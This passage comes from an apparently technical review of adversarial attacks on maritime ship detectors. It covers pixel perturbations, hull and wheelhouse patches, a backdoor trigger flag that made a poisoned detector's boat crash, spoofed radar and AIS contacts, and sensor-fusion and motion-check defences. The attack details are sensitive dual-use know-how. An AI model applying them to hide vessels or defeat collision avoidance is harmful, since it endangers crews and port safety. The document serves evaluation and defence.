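The one-pixel attack most directly tests the complaint about small images, because it is best known for its results on CIFAR-10. Su and colleagues had changed a classifier's label for roughly a quarter to a third of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images by altering a single pixel. The Plymouth team found that altering one pixel was less effective on Bauza's images and thought the higher resolution was the likely reason. They then let the attack alter 50 pixels, again with limited success.

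Even 50 pixels are a very small part of such an image. The same team recorded 4K video on Bauza for a later paper, *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025). If the 2023 images were also 4K, 50 pixels made up 0.0006 per cent of each. One pixel is 0.1 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image, and an attacker would have to change 8,100 pixels to alter that share of a 4K frame. If the team edited the images after the software had shrunk them to 640 by 360, 50 pixels made up 0.02 per cent of each.

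The two experiments differed in more than resolution. Su and colleagues' attack succeeded if the classifier ranked any of nine wrong labels first, while a hiding attack has to push every candidate box over the boat below the threshold. The searches may also have differed. Su and colleagues kept 400 candidate solutions at a time, while the Plymouth team's whole-image attack kept ten and used untuned default settings. If the team searched for single pixels in the same way, they may have missed some that would have worked. The result is consistent with one-pixel attacks being less effective on large frames, but the different task or a poorer search could also explain it.

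Changing the whole image worked much better in at least one case. It lowered the detector's confidence that a boat was present from 0.82 to below the detection threshold of 0.3, so the collision-avoidance software received no detection to react to.

The paper is inconsistent about how the team made this perturbation. The text describes an evolutionary search, the same general approach as in the one-pixel attack, which needs only the detector's scores. The figure caption instead gives the formula for one gradient step:

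$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

This formula is the targeted version of the fast gradient sign method. The minus sign moves the image towards the output the attacker wants, whereas the basic version moves it away from the correct output. Computing it requires the model's parameters $\theta$, which Plymouth has not published. An evaluator would want to know which method the team used, because that determines whether an attacker needs the model file or only a way to query the detector or a copy of it.

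Walter and colleagues also don't give $\epsilon$ for this image, so readers can't compare the change with the usual 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They don't give the boat's final score either. In their 2025 paper, they call 0.3 the default YOLO threshold, but Ultralytics documents a default of 0.25, and the detector might still have found the boat at that threshold.

The pixel tests and the whole-image test suggest that criticism of small-image research should focus on attacks that alter a handful of pixels, which seem to owe much of their success to the small size of the images. The broader weakness, that many slight changes can add up to a wrong answer, also appeared in a marine detector working on much larger images. The benchmark results for detectors in an earlier section show the same weakness, and they are far stronger evidence than this test, which used one picture of a boat.

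### A patch on the wheelhouse

The team also ran the patch experiment on an image file. They used an evolutionary search with 20 candidates over 100 generations to produce a patch, then digitally placed it over a vessel's wheelhouse. The detector stopped reporting the vessel. They note that someone could apply such a patch physically, but they show only the edited image for this attack.

Poor light, rain and waves had already reduced the detector's confidence in the unaltered vessel to 0.57, so the patch had to lower the score by only about 0.27 to hide it, roughly half the drop that the whole-image attack needed. The same patch might have left the score well above the threshold on a clear day, and in slightly worse weather the detector might have missed the vessel without a patch. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of cameras that guard ports, measures misses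 caused by viewing conditions separately from those caused by a patch.

Covering the wheelhouse with anything might reduce the score, because the wheelhouse is one of the features that make a boat look like a boat. In the cloak study, even a plain grey patch had a large effect, but the Plymouth team report no test with a plain patch. The Plymouth image therefore shows that this patch in this position hid this vessel, but not how much the pattern contributed.

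A digital patch has the same colours and sharpness wherever the software puts it. On the water, the camera would view a physical patch through the rain that had made the vessel hard to detect, and on a surface that rolls and turns. The printed posters and shirts in the cloak study lost much of their effect even in easier conditions than these.

Size may be another obstacle. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) found that patches were less successful on ships than on objects in ordinary photographs. It suggests that ships are so large that a patch covers few of their key features. The paper used HRSC2016, a collection of ships photographed from above, and included no physical test. A small motorboat seen from water level would be easier to cover than a container ship.

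Walter and colleagues also say that patches transfer well between models, which would let an attacker build a patch without access to Bauza's detector. They cite earlier work on other detectors but report no test in which a patch built on one model fooled another. Results elsewhere vary widely depending on the pair of models.

### A printed pattern and a tampered model

The only attack the team showed working physically at sea required altering the detector's training data beforehand, which is called data poisoning. The team used a form of poisoning called a backdoor, in which the altered data trains the model to respond wrongly whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is in view.

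The tampered detector detected vessels normally unless the trigger, a multicoloured flag, appeared with one. It then classified the vessel as "trigger", and the collision-avoidance software no longer treated it as a vessel. Walter and colleagues report that the attack worked even from a considerable distance and that the boat running the model crashed into the other vessel.

This collision is the paper's strongest evidence of a system-level effect, since it involved a real boat and not only a detector's output. Some caution is still warranted because the team say they used the smaller stand-in for cases such as a boat run by a poisoned model, and their precautions included manual control of the throttle. If a person controlled the throttle in this run, the software could not have stopped the boat on its own, even with a working detector. The team also don't say how many runs they did.

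A backdoor trigger and an adversarial patch can both be bright printed panels, but they exploit different weaknesses. A patch exploits mistakes that a model makes even when nobody has tampered with its training, so its designer has to search for a pattern that causes them. A backdoor trigger works because someone trained the model to recognise it, just as the model was trained to recognise a buoy. Almost any distinctive pattern would work as the trigger, as long as the detector can see it clearly. The flag's success at sea is therefore not evidence that an adversarial patch would work there.

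The two also call for different defenses. An attacker needs access to the training data to plant a backdoor, so the developer can control who may change the data and check it for alterations. Neither robust accuracy nor a test on ordinary photographs measures this threat, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

As a possible check, the team trained a neural network to detect tampered images. It had a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.88. In a dataset with 100 tampered images, it would flag about 71 of them, along with about ten clean ones. Walter and colleagues suggest using it to select images for closer inspection. Its flags could alert a developer to a problem, but removing only the flagged images would leave about 29 of the 100 tampered ones in place.

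### Sun, salt and the size of the flag

Light was a key factor in how well the printed trigger worked in the sea tests. The detector recognised the pattern more steadily when the light came from behind the moving boat and so fell on the side of the flag that the camera saw.

Salt and water drops on the camera housing made the attack less effective, but they also made the detector worse at classifying objects. A dirty lens is therefore no defence, because it may hide the vessel as well as the trigger, and the boat fails to stop whether the attack or the dirt causes the detector to miss the vessel. The refit specification had included a second forward camera, in a housing with a wiper, as a backup to the main one.

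The team tried patterns from rainbow colours to marine camouflage, and the brighter ones worked over greater distances. They also tried sizes from a sheet of A4 to a plastic panel of 2 by 1 metres, and the detector recognised the larger ones from farther away. The panel is nearly seven times as long as the A4 sheet, so it looks as long to the camera from 67 metres as the sheet does from 10. A pattern that works on a sheet of paper near the camera could therefore fail at the distance where a boat has to decide whether to stop.

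These observations support the warning about laboratory results, because the same trigger and model behaved differently as the light and the state of the lens changed. But Walter and colleagues give no distances or detection rates, and say that measuring the separate effects of patch size, material, sun, sea state and reflections was outside their scope. Their 2025 paper again reports notable differences between laboratory results and sea trials. The 2023 observations also concern a trigger the model had learned, whereas an adversarial patch might depend more on fine detail, which salt and distance remove first.

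### Which attack to expect

Walter and colleagues considered a physical patch one of the most likely attacks on Bauza and thought perturbations of individual video frames much less likely. They ranked the attacks by what an attacker would need, not by how well each had worked in their tests.

To perturb the frames, an attacker would have to change the video between the camera and the detector while the boat was running. Someone with that much access could probably take control of the boat's computer by simpler means. The attacker would also have to finish each perturbation before the next frame arrived, and the per-image attacks in Winter and colleagues' benchmark were far too slow for that.

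The argument about access is stronger than the one about time. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that faster methods could remove the time limit, and so could a single perturbation that works on every frame, but neither would give an attacker access to the video. The team still recommend securing the boat physically, particularly in transport and storage, when someone might reach its computer unnoticed.

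An attacker can use a patch without access to the developer's data, prepare it beforehand, and choose where and when to display it. This is a good reason to test patches first, but it is little evidence that they would succeed. The team thought a patch was the most likely attack, but their evidence for it is one edited image of a vessel in bad weather. Their demonstration at sea was much stronger, but it was of an attack that does require access to the developer's data.

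Their main scenario was an autonomous vessel that fails to recognise a ship, perhaps an oil tanker, at a busy port entrance and collides with it, closing the port. This doesn't fit Bauza very well, because Bauza would stop if it detected any vessel, and in a busy port it would probably have several in view. The rule offers less protection on open water with one other boat in sight, because an attack would only have to suppress one detection.

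If a vessel steered itself around traffic, however, hiding one boat among many could be enough to cause a collision, and a relabelling attack could matter if the software gave way to a tanker but not to a seabird. University of Plymouth's *Marine autonomy USV Bauza* describes a contract with the company Robosys to fit Bauza with control software, including radar and collision avoidance. Marine Technology News reported the contract in August 2025 in *Robosys Wins Contract For USV Integrated Maritime Autonomy Solution*. The Plymouth team had already recommended giving the detector's software data from more than one kind of sensor, and later tested how much this helps.

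## Camera, radar and ship transponder combined on the Plymouth boat

The software that the Plymouth team attacked in 2023 relied on a camera alone, so one detector's error could decide whether the boat stopped. Walter and colleagues then built a system that compares the camera with radar and AIS, the radio transponder that ships use to report their identity and position. They call the approach Data Fusion Cyber Resilience, and they expect deceiving three sources consistently to be much harder than deceiving one.

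The system supports an operator ashore by changing the confidence score displayed for each contact (an object reported by the camera, radar or ship transponder). It doesn't delete suspicious contacts or steer the boat.

### Three detectors and three checks

The system receives radar and AIS data as pictures. Software combines the camera view, the radar display and the AIS chart into one image, and three YOLOv8 detectors search it, one for each kind of contact. Three checks then compare the results.

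The presence check asks whether the other sources also report a contact where they should. The position check asks whether the reported positions agree. Because the radar display shows the scene from above and the camera looks across the water, the software has to convert between the two views. It multiplies a point $\mathbf{p}$ on the radar display by a 3 by 3 matrix $\mathbf{H}$, called a homography, to find the corresponding point in the camera picture:

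$$\mathbf{p}' = \mathbf{H}\mathbf{p}$$

The conversion is approximate, so the system allows a margin of error around each contact. A fixed matrix is also valid only while the camera keeps the same angle to the water, which is unlikely on a small boat in waves. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, mentions that AIS and camera observations can differ in time as well as in position.

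The size check compares the length and width in a ship's AIS message with the size of its radar contact, and a statistical classifier decides whether the two are plausibly the same vessel. A simpler version of the system had accepted false AIS messages that gave the position of a small real object, such as a buoy, because the object also appeared on radar and camera. With the size check, a message giving an oil tanker's dimensions no longer matches a buoy's radar echo.

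### One contact through the update rule

Each check raises or lowers the contact's score:

$$C^{(k)} = \min\Big(\max\big(C^{(k-1)} + \delta^{(k)} s^{(k)},\; 0\big),\; 1\Big)$$

$C^{(0)}$ is the detector's original score, and $s^{(k)}$ is +1 if the contact passes check $k$ and −1 if it fails. The developer chooses the size of each adjustment, $\delta^{(k)}$. The minimum and maximum keep the score between 0 and 1.

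Walter and colleagues mention an increase of 0.3 as an example but don't list the values they used. Suppose the presence check adds 0.3, the position and size checks add 0.2 each, and the camera detector gives a fishing boat a score of 0.50. Radar and AIS both report a contact, which raises the score to 0.80. Their positions agree, which raises it to 1.00, and it stays there after the boat passes the size check. The table adds three other contacts that start at 0.50.

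| Contact | After presence | After position | After size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat on radar and AIS | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Buoy with a tanker's AIS message | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Phantom created by a patch | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kayak with no AIS, too faint for radar | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With these values, the buoy's score rises overall even though it fails the size check. The score would fall only if the developer made that check worth more than the other two combined.

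The kayak gets the same score as the phantom. Walter and colleagues say that the system should penalise a missing contact only when one would be expected, which might keep the kayak from being penalised. But the rule as printed has only pass and fail, with no neutral result. One of their own pictures shows an unmatched AIS contact that kept roughly its original score, so the software may penalise missing matches less than the formula does.

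The paper also gives a version of the formula that adds all three adjustments before applying the limits, which can give a different result. A buoy that started at 0.70 would finish at 0.80 if the software applied the limits after every check, but at 1.00 if it applied them only at the end.

### Four experiments on recordings

The team recorded the camera, radar, chart and AIS displays on Bauza off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. For the measured experiments, they used software to add attacks to these recordings. They also demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but report no success rates, distances or numbers of runs from those trials. The figures below therefore show how the scores changed on real recordings with simulated attacks, not how often the system would protect a boat under way.

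The main measure is the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (t_i - C_i)^2$$

Here $C_i$ is the score of a contact and $t_i$ is the correct answer, 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. Lower values are better. The baseline uses the same detectors without the three checks.

| Test | Baseline | Combined system | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | n/a |
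| Perturbed image | 0.499 | 0.323 | JPEG compression 0.195, added noise 0.499 |
| Patch in the camera view | 0.254 | 0.000 | Adversarial training 0.199 |
| One spoofed contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | n/a |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | n/a |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | n/a |

Without an attack, the average score of real contacts rose from 0.62 to 0.75 across 300 scenes. Some of that rise comes from the rule itself, which adds confidence to any contact that passes. The rise doesn't show that the system finds boats the detectors miss. The scores also became more spread out. The published range implies that at least one real contact ended at 0.23 or lower, below the detectors' threshold of 0.3.

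For the perturbation test, an evolutionary search altered the image until the detectors reported radar and AIS contacts that didn't exist. The attack's size setting was 50, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255, far more than the 8 commonly used on CIFAR-10. False contacts had an average score of 0.69 in the baseline, 0.54 in the combined system and 0.33 after JPEG compression. The combined system lowered the error by 35 per cent, but its average false contact still scored well above the threshold.

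The checks probably helped less here because the attack targeted radar and AIS together. Both displays are part of the same image, so someone who can edit that image can add matching contacts to both. A system that took radar data and AIS messages directly, not from a picture, would not have this weakness, though an attacker could still transmit false AIS messages by radio.

In the patch experiment, an attacker with full knowledge of the camera detector used projected gradient descent to create phantom contacts in the camera view only. These phantoms averaged 0.50 in the baseline and exactly zero in the combined system. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that this result probably depends largely on the lack of matching radar or AIS contacts. A rule that ignored everything seen only by the camera would also have zero error in this test, but it would ignore the kayak too.

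For the competing defence, the team added 197 patches to the training data, about a tenth of the total, and retrained the detector. This lowered the error only from 0.254 to 0.199 and slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. More extensive adversarial training might have done better.

A single spoofed AIS or radar contact also scored zero, since nothing else supported it. With three spoofed contacts, the average score was 0.69, compared with 0.80 in the baseline. Walter and colleagues argue that more contacts improve the defence by giving the checks more information. The error fell between three and five contacts, but it rose from 0.000 to 0.514 between one and three. The most likely explanation is that several false contacts can confirm one another, though this is a guess because the paper doesn't report how often they appeared close together. Its headline claim of up to 100 per cent less error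 from spoofing applies only to the single contact.

The checks also increased processing time from 0.10 seconds per image for the baseline to 0.28 for the combined system. At its cruising speed, Bauza moves less than half a metre in 0.28 seconds, so the delay matters more for faster vessels.

### Compression and distant boats

JPEG compression reduced the perturbation error more than the combined system did. Developers have long used it to protect image classifiers. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Faint, fine patterns often round to zero, and a small adversarial perturbation may disappear with them.

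A ship that fills most of a CIFAR-10 picture can remain recognisable after compression removes fine detail. But a distant boat ten pixels long and five high touches only two to six compression blocks, and much of what distinguishes it from a wave is fine detail. Walter and colleagues warn that compression can erase such boats, and regard this as a bigger problem than the attacks. They don't measure how many boats their compression removed or state how strong the compression was.

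Experiments on other kinds of images support the warning, but only for heavy compression. Bhowmik, Barker and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Compression*, tested three detectors on thermal images of roads. The best of them scored 82.3 per cent mAP on the original images. Its score was 78.9 at JPEG quality 50, 42.6 at quality 10 and 10.9 at quality 5. Retraining it on images compressed to quality 5 raised the last score to 61.3.

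Even after retraining, the three detectors lost the most accuracy on small objects. At quality 5, they lost about 35 per cent of their mAP on objects with an area of up to 32 by 32 pixels, 19 per cent on medium-sized objects and little on large ones. Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, found a similar effect in aerial photographs compressed with a newer format, AVIF. Strong compression cut average precision for objects smaller than 16 by 16 pixels from 8.72 to 4.58 per cent.

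Compression also tends to make detectors miss objects, which is the worse kind of error for collision avoidance. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) attributes roughly half of the detection errors at quality 10 to missed objects. An operator who compresses the video heavily to remove phantoms may therefore miss real boats. Mild compression reduces accuracy much less, but a strong perturbation may survive it, and Walter and colleagues cite earlier work on perturbations built to resist JPEG.

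A remotely operated vehicle may have to compress its video. Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, measured upload speeds on commercial 5G networks and found them below 10 megabits a second almost 70 per cent of the time. They estimated that one car needs up to several hundred megabits a second. In their tests on road scenes, compressing the camera images reduced detection of pedestrians and motorcycles the most. Running the detector on board, before the video is compressed for transmission, avoids this loss.

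### Phantom contacts and hidden vessels

Every attack in the four experiments created false contacts and none hid a real vessel, although the team's main scenario in 2023 was a collision with a ship that the software failed to recognise. Walter and colleagues suggest that using several sensors could also help against patches that conceal objects, but they didn't measure this.

A rule for combining sensors that rejects more phantom vessels also misses more hidden ones. Suppose a camera misses 20 per cent of real boats and reports a false contact in 5 per cent of empty scenes. Suppose also that radar misses 10 per cent and reports a false contact in 4 per cent, and that its errors are independent of the camera's. The table compares a system that requires both sensors to report a contact with one that accepts a report from either.

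| Error | Both required | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real boat missed, no attack | 28% | 2% |
| False contact accepted, no attack | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| Real boat missed, attack hides it from the camera | 100% | 10% |
| False contact accepted, attack creates it on camera | 4% | 100% |

The Plymouth system falls between these extremes because it adjusts a score instead of applying a strict rule. But its patch experiment covers only the case in the last row, where requiring agreement looks best.

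A large ship with a working transponder should remain visible on radar and AIS even if a patch hides it from the camera. Small boats have less protection. *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications* (2023) notes that AIS is compulsory only for certain vessels, including cargo and passenger ships, and that crews can switch it off. *NavEYE* (2026) points out that existing maritime designs that combine only camera and AIS can't detect a vessel without a transponder if the camera misses it.

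For such a boat, the update rule could make a hiding attack worse. If radar detects a small boat with a score of 0.60 and a patch hides it from the camera, failing the presence and position checks would cut the radar score to 0.10 under the adjustments used earlier. A safer rule would let radar alone confirm that something is there, as a radar check for a port camera can do, and use the camera only to help identify it. The Plymouth boat would then have to slow down for more false radar contacts.

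### Attacks on several sensors at once

Fusion relies on agreement between sensors, and research on road vehicles suggests that attackers can sometimes produce that agreement. Many cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects evaded every camera-and-lidar system tested, and a 2024 study that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar together. It also describes a 2022 attack that interfered only with lidar and defeated all eight perception programs tested, some of which also used a camera.

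Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false objects to the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded road scenes, and report that 85.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded. They inserted the data with software instead of building equipment to deceive the sensors. Their result shows that a fusion program may accept false data when the camera and lidar agree, but not how easily someone could make them agree on a road.

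There is little evidence on how well fusion resists a coordinated attack. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles and counted only six that targeted the fusion stage. They also found that researchers often recommended fusion as a defence without testing it against an attacker who knew about it.

The road results don't give success rates for boats. *NavEYE* notes that car radar works very differently from marine radar, and that ships are often several nautical miles apart, too far for the lidar used on cars. Walter and colleagues assume that an attacker would find it very hard to create a radar echo that matches a false AIS message. Their experiments add radar contacts in software, so they don't test that assumption.

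## Port cameras facing disguised boats

The Plymouth boat used its camera to find other vessels and avoid them. Software behind a port camera must instead pick out the one small boat in ordinary traffic whose owner intends harm and may not want it to be recognised.

Ports have practical reasons to want cameras that can detect explosive boats, including disguised ones. In June 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone was found about three nautical miles inside the Romanian port of Constanta, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026). It exploded after the authorities had cleared the area. Romanian officials said its communications had been jammed at sea, so it probably drifted in by accident. Counter-IED Report's *Houthi USV WBIED attacks targeting merchant ships in the Red Sea, Yemen* describes three kinds of explosive boat that the Houthi movement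 has used: a converted patrol boat, a purpose-built craft, and fishing boats chosen as camouflage.

Reifschneider, of Duke University, compared an adversarial patch on the hull with an ordinary physical disguise as ways of deceiving a port camera. Reifschneider tested only the patches on detectors, and for the disguise considered what a port could do once it had worked.

### The images and the detectors

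Reifschneider merged four public collections of ship pictures with a new set showing uncrewed surface vessels (USVs). The combined set has 25,262 images and 71,501 labelled vessels, but only 261 of the images, with 300 boats, belong to the USV class. Reifschneider used pictures taken from moving vessels only for training, so that every test image shows the view from shore.

Three detectors were trained on this collection. Reifschneider used two of them, a small and a large YOLO11 model, to build the patches. The third, a transformer detector called RT-DETR, was not used to build them. In the shore test images, the detectors found 91 to 96 per cent of the undisguised USVs and gave 84 to 96 per cent the correct class.

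Software pasted a square patch onto the lower hull, typically 35 per cent as wide as the shorter side of the boat's bounding box. The test left out boats whose box was less than 32 pixels on its shorter side. At 32 pixels, a typical patch is only 11 pixels across. The results therefore don't cover more distant boats, which port operators would most like to identify early.

The test also simulated seven viewing conditions, each at five levels from none to severe: changes of scale, rotation, motion blur, glare, spray, a low camera angle and a rough sea. The patches had been optimised using the same simulations (expectation over transformation again), so the test left out the kinds of spray and glare that would occur at a real port but weren't covered by the optimisation.

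### Misses that the weather causes

Severe blur can make a detector miss a boat that has no patch on it. If an evaluator adds a patch and blur together and attributes every missed boat to the patch, the count can include boats that the detector would have missed because of blur alone.

Reifschneider corrects for this by excluding any boat that the viewing condition had already hidden before the patch was added. In an invented example, a detector finds 40 boats in clear images but misses 12 of them under heavy blur. With both blur and a patch, it misses the same 12 and 6 more. The correction counts only those 6 as hidden by the patch, instead of all 18.

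| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw miss rate with patch and blur | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Miss rate from blur alone | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Corrected success rate of the patch | 6 of the 28 still visible | 21% |

The raw rate is more than twice the corrected one. A patch with no effect would still have a raw rate of 30 per cent.

The raw miss rate is still worth reporting, because a port operator needs to know how often the camera misses a boat for any reason. But it doesn't measure the patch's effect, because it includes misses the patch didn't cause.

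This problem appears in an experiment on cars seen from above. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added simulated snow, rain, fog and changes in light to overhead pictures. Without a patch, the detector's mAP fell from 56.2 to 34.2 per cent. With the same weather and a patch on the car's roof, it was 7.1 per cent. Someone who compared that with the original 56.2 per cent would blame the patch for a loss of 49 points, although the weather alone accounts for 22 of them.

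After the correction, the boats counted as hidden by the patch still include any that blur had brought close to the detection threshold and that a blank panel would also have hidden.

### How often the patches hid a boat

The main results come from the base viewing condition, which has little or no weather to correct for. A patch counted as successful if no box overlapping the boat scored above the detection threshold.

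| Attacker's access | Detector under attack | Boats hidden |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Small YOLO11 | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| White-box | Large YOLO11 | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Grey-box (patch built on the other YOLO11) | Small and large YOLO11 | 18–29% |
| Black-box (patch built on YOLO11) | RT-DETR | 5–8% |

The samples are small, with six successes in 33 attempts giving a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 34 per cent, and eight in 35 giving about 12 to 39 per cent. Reifschneider warns against drawing conclusions from single-digit differences between detectors or levels of access. In particular, the grey-box attacks did not really outperform the white-box ones.

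The drop on RT-DETR is larger, which fits the weak transfer to transformer detectors in the digital benchmarks. But 8 per cent is probably three boats out of 37, which gives an interval of about 3 to 21 per cent that overlaps both white-box intervals. The study included no patch built directly against RT-DETR, so the detector's resistance to an attacker with full access is unknown.

Severe glare and spray made the patches more effective, raising the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, while a rough sea had little effect. The miss rate on RT-DETR never exceeded 16.7 per cent. At the most severe settings for scale, rotation, blur and low camera angle, some boats went undetected even without a patch, so Reifschneider treats those results as measuring the viewing condition rather than the patch.

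A second set of patches was designed to change the label "USV" to a harmless one, fishing or recreational. None of 420 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But they reuse a few dozen images. The total matches 33, 35 and 37 images on the three detectors, each attacked with patches from two models and with two target labels. If the boats are the independent units, there are at most a few dozen, and zero successes on 37 boats would only show that the rate is below about 8 per cent, at the same confidence level.

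The failure is a little surprising, since Reifschneider cites a 2022 attack that made detectors label cars as buses in more than 90 per cent of trials. The boats were smaller targets and the USV class had far less training data, but the experiment didn't test whether either difference caused the failure. It also used only one method of making patches. Reifschneider therefore doesn't claim that relabelling a boat is impossible.

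### Does the pattern matter?

The failed relabelling attempts hid some boats as a side effect. The small YOLO11 still reported a USV in 26 or 27 of 33 images and the large one in 26 or 27 of 35. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the images therefore lost their USV box, about the same share as in the attacks meant to hide the boat.

One explanation is that both kinds of patch were optimised to lower the USV score. Another is that covering part of a small hull hides some boats whatever the pattern, as with the plain grey patch in the cloak study. Reifschneider reports no test with a blank sticker, so the two explanations can't be told apart from the data. White-box attackers had no clear advantage, which would fit the second explanation but might also be chance, given so few images.

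Overhead experiments on cars suggest that the second explanation is plausible. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared each optimised roof decal with an unoptimised one of the same size. The optimised decals hid the vehicle from four object detectors in only 3 to 7 per cent of cases, and simply having a decal on the roof accounted for between half and nine tenths of that effect. For one detector, the optimised decal hid the vehicle in 5.3 per cent of cases and the unoptimised one in 4.9 per cent.

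Woo and Lee also tested a random pattern as a control. When placed on the roof, it cut mAP from 56.2 to 20.0 per cent, while the optimised patch cut it to 6.0 per cent. They attribute the fall mainly to the optimised pattern, but on these figures the random one accounts for 36 of the 50 points. The detector's confidence fits their explanation better, since it dropped by 73 per cent with the optimised patch and 29 per cent with the random one.

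This means that the 18 per cent is best read as the combined effect of a patch, panel and pattern, but it does not show that a blank sticker would have hidden as many boats at a port.

### Hidden from the camera or given the wrong label

A port that also has radar would respond very differently to a hidden boat and a mislabelled one. A patch on the hull doesn't hide the boat from radar, so if the camera's detector misses it, the radar has a track with no matching camera detection, and a simple program can raise an alarm. Reifschneider calls this a presence check. The fusion system aboard the Plymouth boat also compared sensors, but it treated a missing match as a reason to lower confidence in a contact, not as a reason to investigate it.

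The presence check doesn't help against a disguised boat. The radar and the camera both detect a boat, and the classifier labels it "fishing", so nothing triggers an alarm.

An attacker doesn't need machine learning to disguise a boat. If the attacker uses a real fishing boat, a detector's "fishing boat" label is correct about its appearance. The boat that struck the cargo ship *Tutor* in the Red Sea in June 2024 seemed to have dummies on board, according to The War Zone's *First Look At Houthi Kamikaze Drone Boat That Struck Cargo Ship*. Dummies would work on a human lookout as well as on a camera.

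The most dangerous result in the patch experiment would have been a hostile boat labeled as harmless. No patch achieved this, but a physical disguise may do so without any attack on the model. Reifschneider assumed that a disguised boat gets a harmless label and did not measure how often it does. The shore test images could not have been used to measure this for speedboats, because nothing in them is labeled as a recreational speedboat.

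The argument that a hidden boat matters less also depends on the presence check, which the study assumes but doesn't test. The detectors missed 4 to 9 per cent of undisguised USVs in ordinary test images. They presumably miss innocent small boats too, and more of them in rain or low sun. Each miss would leave an unmatched radar track, so in bad weather the alarm could sound often enough for staff to stop trusting it. The raw miss rate is the relevant figure here because the program can't distinguish a boat hidden by a patch from one hidden by the weather.

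### Comparing the label with the movement

Reifschneider proposes dealing with disguised boats by checking whether a boat moves as its label suggests. The idea comes from PercepGuard, a program for self-driving cars that compares an object's label with its path across the picture. PercepGuard takes both from the camera, so an attack on the camera can affect both, whereas the port version takes the movement from radar.

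It compares the boat's speed, and the rate at which the boat is closing on the protected site, with limits for the class that the camera reports. Exceeding either limit raises a flag. The limits come from ordinary traffic, and each is set to flag about 5 per cent of innocent encounters. No recorded USV attack tracks are publicly available, but setting the limits does not require any examples of attacks.

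The traffic data were a week of AIS reports from the US coast in June 2023, covering 153,811 voyages. For each simulated attack, Reifschneider kept the first part of a real voyage and replaced the rest with a computed approach to the site. The closing-rate part flagged 94 to 95 per cent of direct approaches at moderate speed by boats labelled recreational. More elaborate statistical models flagged at most 81 per cent.

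The cost is in false alarms, which fell very unevenly on the innocent traffic held back for testing.

| Innocent encounters | Flagged by either part | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All vessels | 37 of 757 | 4.9% |
| Recreational boats | 31 of 253 | 12.3% |
| Everything else | 6 of 504 | 1.2% |

Recreational boats made up a third of the encounters and more than four fifths of the false alarms. If 200 of them pass a port on a summer Saturday, their false alarm rate of 12.3 per cent would mean about 25 false alarms that day, compared with ten at the overall rate of 4.9 per cent. Recreational boats are also the most important class, because a fast hostile boat can most plausibly pass as one.

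Boats that come close cause even more alarms. The closing-rate part of the check alone flagged, at some point, 31 per cent of the innocent voyages that came close enough to be used in the main simulated attacks. A port would need someone to look at these boats quickly, and Reifschneider presents the check as a way to decide which boats to look at first, not as proof of hostile intent.

All of these rates could change with real radar, because the test used AIS data in its place throughout. AIS gives each vessel a clean, named track, whereas radar produces false echoes, loses small boats among waves and can split one boat into two tracks. The test also assumed that the software always matches each radar track to the right boat in the picture, which is hardest in the crowded water where the check would be most useful. Many small boats carry no AIS, so the data leave out some of the traffic a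 port would be checking.

### Patches against ship detection from above

Most other research on hiding ships from detectors uses aerial or satellite images, and its success rates look much higher. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* reports white-box success rates of 49 to 58 per cent on three sizes of YOLOv5, roughly double those for the hull patches. It also tests random-noise patches, a control that the port study lacks. These succeeded only 7 to 10.5 per cent of the time, so most of the effect on these images comes from the pattern.

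The paper describes its transfer tests as black-box, but it only transferred patches between different sizes of YOLOv5, which Reifschneider would call grey-box. The patches succeeded in 31 to 50 per cent of those tests. The paper tested no other kind of detector, so it has no result to compare with the 5 to 8 per cent on RT-DETR.

These rates are a poor guide to how well the patches would work against a port camera. A patch for an overhead camera lies on the deck, where a camera on the quay would see it edge-on or not at all. The detectors had a single class, "ship", so the experiments did not test whether a hostile boat could pass as a harmless one. The method did darken the ships, blur them or add rain during optimisation, which raised the success rate on the largest model from 42 to 54 per cent and made almost no difference on the smallest.

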